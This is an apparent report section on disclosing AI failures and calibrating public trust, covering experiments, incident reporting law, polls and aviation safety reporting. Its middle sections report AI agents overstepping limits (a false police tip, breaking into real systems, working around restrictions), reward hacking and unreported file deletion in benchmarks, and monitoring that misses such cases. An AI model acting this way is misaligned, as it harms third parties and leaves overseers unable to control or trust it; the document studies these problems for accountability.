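Statisticians face a milder form of the same problem whenever they admit that a figure is uncertain. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read about the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature, and the results were similar for all three topics:

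| What participants read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Participants noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or a sentence, but only the sentence clearly reduced their trust. That may have been reasonable. The range for unemployment was less than 5% either side of the figure, and someone who read only "somewhat higher or lower" could easily have imagined a bigger error.

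Across all four experiments, giving the uncertainty as a range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and giving it in words lowered trust by 0.55. The effects on trust in the source were smaller, at 0.03 and 0.21. The researchers then ran a version on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain, but had no clear effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same result for COVID-19 figures, from a later experiment with 10,519 people. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

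People with favourable views of immigration trusted the immigration figure and its source more than people with unfavourable views did, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way.

Stating uncertainty as a range barely reduced trust in the statisticians, but it also barely helped readers tell a precise figure from a rough one. That second result is disappointing, and it is the most important one for calibration. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some participants and doubled it for others. The figure should have seemed about four times as uncertain with the widest range as with the narrowest, but participants saw no clear difference. They trusted the narrow range slightly more than the original, but did not clearly trust the widest range less than either. People had no way to know what counted as a wide range for unemployment, just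 as a doctor can't judge a program's error rate without something to compare it with.

The statisticians also gained no extra trust from being candid, whereas the health authorities did. This is probably because a vague message about a vaccine can look evasive, which makes an open one look honest by comparison. A plain unemployment figure doesn't look evasive, so candour gave the statisticians no such advantage. If this explanation is right, a company will gain most from admitting failures when people already suspect it of hiding them.

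Neither kind of experiment tested what happens when an organisation admits that its own product harmed someone. A range around an unemployment figure implies no fault, so admitting an AI system's failure could well reduce trust more than these results suggest.

### Following advice one distrusts

A disclosure can lower people's trust and still make them more likely to follow the advice. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) showed this with conflicts of interest. In its first experiment, 120 advisers each recommended one of two dice to a stranger, who then chose one to roll for a prize. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot study preferred it. But many of the advisers could win a prize only if the stranger chose die B, and most of those advisers recommended B.

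When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of the strangers chose the worse die, compared with 76% when the advisers disclosed it in writing. Among people whose adviser recommended die B, those who read the disclosure were less inclined to think the adviser had put their interests first (2.86 versus 3.35 out of 5). They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. With more valuable prizes, 30% chose the worse die without disclosure and 75% with it.

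Disclosure did less harm when it didn't come from the adviser. In a third experiment, some people learned of the adviser's interest from their own instructions, which asked them not to mention it. They trusted the advice about as little as people the adviser had told, but 53% of them chose the worse die, compared with 75% of the other group. Letting people decide in private, or change their minds later, also reduced the pressure to follow the advice. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports that people also feel this pressure because they worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias.

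These experiments tested the disclosure of motives, not errors, and a chatbot user who rejects an answer has nobody to offend. The pressure seems more likely to arise when a person passes on an AI system's output. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that the scan program sometimes misses bleeds but that she is happy with today's all-clear. The patient now has more reason to ask for a second reading, but may find it harder to ask because asking would imply that the doctor's judgement is poor. A leaflet from the hospital and a form the patient can fill in at home might work better than a frank conversation.

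Disclosure can even make advice more persuasive by making the adviser look knowledgeable. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* that a blogger's disclosure increased readers' trust in the blogger's expertise, though the effect weakened when they thought carefully about the disclosure. A long technical account of an AI system's failures could impress a hurried reader in the same way and raise her trust in the system for reasons unrelated to its record.

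### Admitting the use of AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who admitted using AI were trusted less. More than 5,000 people took part, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. A positive view of technology reduced the loss of trust only slightly, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025). The university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* adds that trust still fell when people said that the AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output.

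The penalty comes from breaking a social expectation. Schilke and Reimann found that people expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work done with AI seems less legitimate to them. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up, attributes the loss of trust to breaking human-centred norms that people take for granted.

None of this shows what happens when someone admits that an AI system has failed, because the participants were judging a person and learned nothing about a system's record. To test failure disclosure, researchers would have to tell every participant that AI was involved and vary only the system's record.

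Even disclosing AI use doesn't always reduce trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels on news articles and found that detailed disclosures reduced readers' trust but one-line labels didn't. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often. Failure disclosures are often meant to encourage such checking, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the most useful effect. The evidence is also geographically narrow. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* reports that the AI disclosure studies it reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants.

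Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed a person's use of AI. The same might be true of failures. A hospital that conceals its program's errors may risk a similar loss of trust if someone else reveals them, and perhaps a greater one, since hiding a danger to patients is worse than hiding help with an essay. But this is only a plausible guess, because the experiments compared ways of learning about AI use, not AI failures.

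The two kinds of disclosure can also arrive together. A patient who reads that her hospital's AI program misses 5% of bleeds may also be learning that the hospital uses AI. Suppose her trust in the hospital's scan results starts at 80 out of 100, falls to 65 when she learns that AI reads the scans, and rises to 75 when she sees the program's good record. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that publishing the record lowered her trust by 5 points, although the record itself raised it by 10.

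## Who reports AI failures and what the reports leave out

The company that builds an AI system usually knows the most about its failures and has obvious reasons not to disclose them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that silence may not help a seller, because customers will assume that the seller would have shared good news.

### When silence is bad news

Suppose five hospitals use scan-reading programs that miss 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of bleeds. Each hospital knows its own rate, can publish it at no cost and can't lie about it. If none of them publishes, patients will expect the average, 6%, so the two best hospitals gain by publishing. The other three average 8%, so the hospital at 6% then gains by publishing too. The hospital at 8% follows, since patients would otherwise expect 9%. Only the worst hospital stays silent, and patients can work out its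 rate from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, governments would have little need to require disclosure.

The process stops early if too few patients infer from a hospital's silence that its rate is high. Suppose some patients assume 6% whenever a hospital publishes nothing, while the rest realise that a silent hospital must be at 8% or 10% and expect 9%. If more than a third of patients assume 6%, the average expectation falls below 8%, and the hospital at 8% does better to publish nothing.

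Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how people interpret silence in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. First players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many guessers guessed too high when the number was hidden. Guessers did better when they were repeatedly told what the hidden numbers had been, but patients seldom get that kind of feedback about a hospital that publishes nothing.

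Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Alan Mathios (2000) studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became mandatory. Makers of low-fat dressings had already labelled them, but the unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat. Those with the most fat lost sales once every bottle had a label.

Silence is also hard to interpret if a company may not know its own failure rate. Suppose half of the hospitals at each level have never tested their programs. A patient who reasons perfectly should then expect a silent hospital to miss about 6.9% of bleeds, because most silent hospitals have no figure to publish. Tested hospitals that miss 8% or 10% can stay silent, and patients will assume they miss fewer than they do. A rule that makes hospitals test their programs could therefore lead to more disclosure even if it doesn't require them to publish the results.

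### Present channels

News of AI failures reaches the public in several ways, and each leaves out different things:

| Channel | Who selects the cases | Denominator | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own reports | The developer | Often for tests, seldom for incidents | Sometimes an outside reviewer, on agreed terms |
| Incident databases | People who submit cases, and editors | No | Editors, mostly from public sources |
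| Outside evaluators | The evaluator, within the access it has | Yes, for its own tests | Often nobody, if the tests are private |
| Journalists | Reporters and their sources | Seldom | Editors and other news outlets |
| Legal reports | The company, applying a legal definition | Seldom | A regulator, usually in private |

Developers publish a system card with a new model that describes how they tested it and what they found, and these cards can include useful failure rates. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or single responses. But an AI agent may produce hundreds of completions during one job. At a rate of 0.01%, 500 independent completions would have about a 5% chance of including at least one circumvention.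 The reported rate also leaves out any circumventions the monitoring missed.

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a failure and writing it down. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, many of them based on news stories, and the OECD's monitor collects cases from the news automatically. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI systems may have failed twice as often, or journalists may have covered the failures twice as much. Compulsory reporting doesn't solve this by itself. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their medical devices, yet the FDA warns against calculating failure rates from those reports alone.

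Journalists can publish what a company would rather hide, but their stories about AI developers often start from the developer's own announcement. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported what Anthropic had disclosed that day.

Outside evaluators can look for failures themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that a British safety evaluation had caught the two companies' agents taking unauthorised actions online. Evaluators can also miss failures. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts cheating by having a language model read the record of each run, and it treats its results as lower bounds because the model misses some cases.

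### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires two groups to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Makers of high-risk systems must tell a national authority within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if somebody has died. The requirement for makers of high-risk systems will have little effect until the EU's delayed rules for those systems apply, from December 2027 at the earliest.

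California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public-records law, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

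These deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. The definitions also leave out most everyday errors and many near misses. For example, if a model sent police a false tip and their website treated it as spam, the incident would probably not meet any of the definitions.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

That happened on 18 July 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed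 that it had never reached investigators.

Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorted the cases into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It described the impact as minimal.

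The examples show that Claude sometimes works around an obstacle when it should stop, but not how often. Anthropic was willing to disclose this, apparently without a legal duty. The dates don't explain the delay. Anthropic may have taken most of the 81 days to notice the tip, which would suggest weak monitoring, or it may have noticed early and been slow to tell the police.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures show that a first account can be incomplete. On 30 July, the company reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access, which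 staff found while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had been biased towards that conclusion and had acted recklessly. Readers of the July account would have expected better isolation from the internet to solve the problem, but the revised account gave them reason to doubt the models' behaviour as well. Anthropic said it had limited its first analysis so that it could disclose quickly. That seems reasonable, provided readers treat early explanations as provisional and companies correct them as openly as Anthropic did.

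The three incidents that Anthropic found among 141,000 transcripts involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident makes seven runs among 481 million, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures how often a model causes harm when it has the opportunity. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

### What the public version omitted

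Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, the company admitted that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers. The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers don't want) from "very low" to "low".

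METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, read the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

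Someone who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in it was true. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security rather than to avoid embarrassment, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help an attacker, or perhaps a misaligned model, evade it. But the public can't tell which reason applied without seeing the examples. Readers of METR's review learned that the missing evidence should lower their trust in the monitoring, but not what that evidence was.

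How much weight readers should give such a review depends on what the company could have stopped METR from publishing. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither, but under those terms the public might never hear of a review that a company vetoed. METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster, but METR could disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

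*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also gives an example of an accurate statement that leaves a misleading impression. Anthropic's public report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Few readers would have guessed from the public wording that the figure was so close to 2.

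A reviewer with this much access still depends on the company that grants it. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that the arrangement raised questions about independence. But a reviewer with no access would have had only the public report and would have missed the evidence that changed METR's opinion of the monitoring.

### The same test for every model

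Anthropic's disclosures can't show whether its models behave worse than other companies'. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Comparing models fairly requires giving them the same tasks.

The security company Gray Swan does this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of its tests, which covers 20 models, measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

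InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is good evidence that a company should expect less cheating from the Claude models than from Gemini 3.8 Flash on similar work. It doesn't mean that Claude will cheat on 4.1% of that company's tasks.

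A rough estimate for ordinary use needs another number:

cheating rate in use = share of tasks that offer a chance to cheat × cheating rate on those tasks

Suppose every Gray Swan scenario offers a chance to cheat, but only one ordinary task in a hundred does. If the models behaved as they did in the test, Claude Fable 5.2 would cheat on about one task in 2,400 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about one in 160. Both rates could be far higher for an agent that often runs into broken tools and impossible deadlines. Only someone with records of real use, usually the developer or the customer, can estimate how often real tasks offer a chance to cheat.

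The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A score of about 4% could come from a model that cheats once in 25 runs on every scenario, or from one that always cheats on a single scenario and never on the other 24. A user could avoid the second model's cheating by not giving it that kind of task, as long as Gray Swan published enough detail to identify the task. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Gray Swan has classified the behaviour fairly.

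*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about how a model will behave in more serious situations. This view has some support in research that Anthropic published in August, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But a low cheating score on ordinary tasks is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because a model may behave differently when the stakes, the length of the job or its beliefs about being tested change. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found.

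### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about the incident.

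In 1976, the American aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and others can send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an accidental violation within ten days, although crimes and accidents don't qualify.

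AI developers could copy much of this. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so any other developer using that partner would have wanted an early warning, as TWA's pilots would have. An engineer who had left a test connected to the internet might also be more willing to tell a neutral body than to tell a manager. Such a scheme would help developers learn from failures, but it wouldn't measure how often they happen. NASA cautions that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Aviation gets its accident rates by counting accidents separately and dividing by the number of flights or hours flown.

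Accident investigation also works for AI, and in one respect it is easier. Anthropic could restart its models from chosen points in the transcripts and change what they saw, whereas an investigator can't fly a crashed plane again. When Anthropic made the simulation look less plausible, Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments helped the company revise its July explanation.

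In other respects, the comparison with aviation is less encouraging. A plane crash is hard to overlook, but the police had a false murder tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it. Lessons about an aircraft type stay useful because it can fly for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before investigators finish studying its failure. Behavior can also change between versions, as in Anthropic's simulation, where Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions roughly 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Airlines also lose little by telling competitors about a confusing instruction, while AI developers fear that details of their systems will help rivals catch up.

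Investigators' powers differ as well. The NTSB, which investigated the *Royal Majesty*, is independent of the aviation regulator and can compel companies to hand over evidence. METR is investigating Anthropic's break-ins under an initial eight-week contract that can be extended only if Anthropic agrees.

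## Whether a whole public can have calibrated trust

An investigator with the NTSB's powers could find out why one AI system failed and publish the answer. Calibrating a whole country's trust would take more, because people use different systems for different tasks, and many use none. Polls are the usual evidence of how much the public trusts AI, but most can't show whether people trust it too much or too little.

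### What pollsters have asked

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gathers the main international surveys, including one by the polling company Ipsos and another by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a U.S. poll that the Pew Research Center published in August. In Britain, YouGov and two Oxford researchers, Enock and Margetts (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026), ran surveys in the same month.

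| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March–April 2025, 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | 59% agreed |
| Melbourne and KPMG, in Stanford HAI | November 2024–January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries | Do you rely on AI's output, and would you share the information it needs? | 53% of employees trusted AI for work |
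| McClain and Park | June 2026, 3,488 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| YouGov | December 2025, 1,287 UK adults | Do you trust AI to provide information or recommendations? | 28% did, 42% did not |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025, 2,002 UK adults | Do you trust the accuracy of chatbots' information on health, elections and three other public topics? | 63% to 70% did, at least somewhat |

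Ipsos and Pew asked about benefits and feelings, not trust. The two British surveys asked about trust, but their results differ by more than 30 points. YouGov asked about "AI" and let people give a neutral answer, which 26% did. Enock and Margetts described chatbots, gave examples and then asked about particular topics. They also recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of their participants, 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good.

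Trust also depends on the task. Four days later, YouGov asked another sample about trusting AI to make decisions or take actions, and only 14% said they did, though YouGov's summary gives 18%.

### Trust and use

People's stated trust in AI is a poor guide to whether they use it. In YouGov's poll, 59% of adults had used AI in the past year, about twice as many as trusted it for information. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used chatbots. Among those who didn't, 45% gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, but more cited a lack of interest (60%) or worry about their personal information (54%).

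Someone who uses a chatbot she distrusts may be acting sensibly if she checks its answers. Few surveys ask about checking. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. Neither figure shows how often employees did these things or what was at stake.

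*Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, published in October 2026, compares the EU countries where people use generative AI most and least. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, rating their trust at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for Danes. The gap in use was widest at work and in education, so it probably reflects skills and opportunities more than trust. Growing use hasn't clearly raised Danes' trust. Between October 2023 and December 2025, the share who used generative AI privately rose from 33% to 62%, but a Danish research centre's index of trust in AI stayed at a low 0.41.

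Country averages can't show whether the Danes who use AI are the ones who trust it. The samples also differ. The usage figures represent each country's whole population, but 56% of the Romanians in the trust survey had a degree. In that survey, more Romanians than Danes said they used AI regularly (62% versus 57%).

### Why the answers can't show miscalibration

The word "AI" doesn't identify a particular system or task. When Pew asked Americans in February what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images or videos, 1% medicine, and less than 0.5% driverless cars. A poll about trust in "AI" is therefore weak evidence of how much people trust the hospital's scan program.

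Asking about one sector narrows the question a little. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2025) found that 39% of adults trusted AI to complete some tasks in public transport and 31% did not. But "some tasks" could mean planning timetables or driving trains.

People's answers about trust also depend on more than how reliable they think AI is. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of respondents trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs. Someone who dislikes AI companies may say she distrusts AI even if she thinks its answers are accurate. Fear for jobs may even reflect a belief that AI is capable, since an unreliable program would replace fewer people.

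A statistical model of the Melbourne and KPMG answers supports this. Trust in AI was linked much more strongly to confidence in AI's developers and regulation (a coefficient of 0.62) than to people's knowledge, skills and training (0.11).

A figure such as "53% trust AI" counts people, each of whom might trust AI slightly or completely. It isn't comparable with an accuracy rate, so even if every system were right 53% of the time, the match would be a coincidence.

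Trends are no easier to interpret. The share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Although AI became far more capable over those years, the fall may not mean that undertrust grew, because a more capable system can also bring more drawbacks, and some people may have expected too much in 2023. The question's wording also matters. In June 2026, ONS (2026) found that only 13% of adults in Great Britain saw more benefits than risks, but its question offered "equal benefits and risks" as an answer, which 43% chose.

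Pollsters could avoid these problems by asking people how many scans out of 100 a named program reads correctly and comparing the answers with the program's test results.

### Public estimates of error rates

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) came close to measuring whether a whole public's trust is calibrated. The German study asked a representative sample of 3,086 people about algorithms that predict loan defaults, reoffending, job applicants' suitability and health behaviour. Most people underestimated the errors, and they were willing to accept even fewer errors than they expected. So they trusted the algorithms too much, but might have rejected them if they had known the real error rates.

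*Consumers’ Beliefs and Trust in Predictive Analytics* reports on questions included in SOEP, a German household survey. Some participants answered about computer programs and others about human experts, and estimates for the two didn't differ consistently. Perhaps people mainly underestimated how hard it is to predict someone's behaviour, whoever makes the prediction.

SOEP files the study's questions under 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, so the results can't show what people now expect of chatbots. The credit scoring result may be less out of date. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends partly on unforeseeable events such as illness, so better software can remove only some of the errors. A chatbot's error rate on factual questions can fall sharply from one version to the next, so an estimate of it that was once too low may now be too high.

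Americans may now underrate AI. In forecasts that Stanford HAI summarises, the public agreed with experts about AI's future capabilities in only 9% of cases, and expected slower progress than experts did in 71% of the rest. But experts can be wrong, and a forecast of future capabilities isn't an estimate of how often current systems err.

Gallup's comparison of AI with people is more useful for calibration because it names a task and, unlike a bare error rate, includes a standard to judge AI against. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023. The share who thought so had fallen by 7 percentage points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. The opinion about driving should be the easiest to test, since companies and regulators count crashes and miles. But people could have had either a driver-assistance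 feature or a robotaxi in mind, and the two have different safety records.

### When the average is right and nobody is

Suppose a program that checks benefit claims is right 80% of the time, and a pollster finds that the public's average estimate is also 80%. Half of the public may think the program is always right, and the other half may think it is right 60% of the time. The average is exactly right, but everyone is wrong by 20 points. Two calculations show the difference:

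- Average error = average of (estimate − accuracy) = 0 points
- Average size of error = average of |estimate − accuracy| = 20 points

Now suppose the agency publishes a record of 80 correct decisions out of 100. If S is 10 in the updating rule, the believers' estimate falls to about 82% and the sceptics' rises to about 78%. Nearly everyone is then well calibrated, but the average is still 80%. A pollster who reported only the average would conclude that the disclosure had no effect.

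An average can also make a useless disclosure look successful. Suppose the correct estimate is 80%, and half of the public starts there while the other half starts at 100%. A vague warning then lowers everybody's estimate by 10 points. The average falls from 90% to the correct 80%, but the people who were right are now 10 points too low, and the average size of the error is still 10 points.

Some errors are harmless, however. In the earlier example of the $20 check, an output was worth checking if it had less than a 98% chance of being right. If a program is right 80% of the time, people who think it is right 60% of the time and people who think it is right 90% of the time will both check, as they should. Only those who put the figure above 98% will make the wrong choice. The share of the public whose error leads to a bad decision is therefore more informative than the average level of trust.

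### Users, subjects and citizens

Those decisions depend on a person's position. Users choose whether to consult a chatbot and whether to accept its answer. People subject to a system, such as patients whose scans a program reads, often have no such choice. Citizens judge whether a hospital or government should use an AI system. Most people are in all three positions at different times.

Users can learn from some of their mistakes and stop using a system that disappoints them, which makes the opinions of the remaining users hard to interpret. Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). But people who found it unhelpful have presumably stopped asking, and information can seem helpful without being accurate.

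People may feel differently about AI they choose to use than about AI someone else uses on them. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Yet 20% of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots for medical advice. One person could do both without contradiction, because she can ignore a chatbot but may not know that AI read her scan.

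Calibrated trust still helps people subject to a system if they can challenge its decisions. Suppose an agency's program rejects a claim worth $3,000, and appealing takes time the claimant values at $100 and always corrects a mistake. She should appeal if the rejection has more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong (100 ÷ 3,000). To estimate that chance, she needs to know how often the program's rejections are wrong, which she can't tell from its overall accuracy. If she can neither appeal nor opt out, calibrating her trust won't change what happens to her.

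The possible consequences also affect which errors people will accept. Rebitschek and colleagues found that unemployment and household income influenced people's tolerance of mistakes in judging job applicants and borrowers.

Citizens have to consider more than reliability. YouGov asked Britons what they would never trust AI to do, regardless of the circumstances. Of those asked, 66% would never trust it to make political decisions, and 72% would never trust it to act for them without approval of each action. An answer that holds regardless of the circumstances is probably a view about who should decide, since an estimate of accuracy would depend on the circumstances. Someone may know a program's exact error rate and still object that it denies people a hearing. Someone else may accept a program that makes many errors because the clerks it replaces made more. Neither is necessarily trusting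 the program too much or too little.

### Trusting those who vouch for AI

People generally rely on institutions to check that medicines and bridges are safe, rather than reading the trials or the engineers' calculations themselves. Bran Knowles and John Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that public trust in AI depends on similar institutions. They distinguish a user's trust in a particular system from the public's trust in AI generally, and trace public distrust to the lack of a developed regulatory system. They think documents about how a company built and tested a system are mainly for auditors, who can understand them and enforce the rules, and that the public needs to see that these auditors exist and do their job.

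The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and later work, argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't, rather than to increase trust. To do that, people need evidence of who is honest, competent and reliable. She also criticizes polls about trust in general, because people place trust selectively. For example, a parent may trust a teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She warns that transparency can give people large amounts of information they have no means of assessing.

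An approval can condense that information into something a patient can use. Suppose 100 programs apply for approval and 80 of them are sound. A careful regulator approves 76 of the sound programs and 2 of the 20 unsound ones. A patient who knows only that this regulator approved her hospital's program can be 97% confident that it is sound (76 ÷ 78).

But she must now decide how far to trust the regulator instead of the program. If a lax regulator approves the same 76 sound programs but also 18 unsound ones, an approved program has an 81% chance of being sound (76 ÷ 94), barely better than the 80% she could have assumed without a regulator.

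There is little sign that people's trust in these institutions is calibrated. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 47% of Romanians but only 36% of Danes thought current laws and safeguards for AI were adequate. The EU's AI Act covers both countries, but almost none of its rules applied when the survey was done, so neither group could have judged the Act by its results. General trust in institutions doesn't explain the difference, since 67% of Danes tended to trust their parliament in spring 2026 and only 25% of Romanians did.

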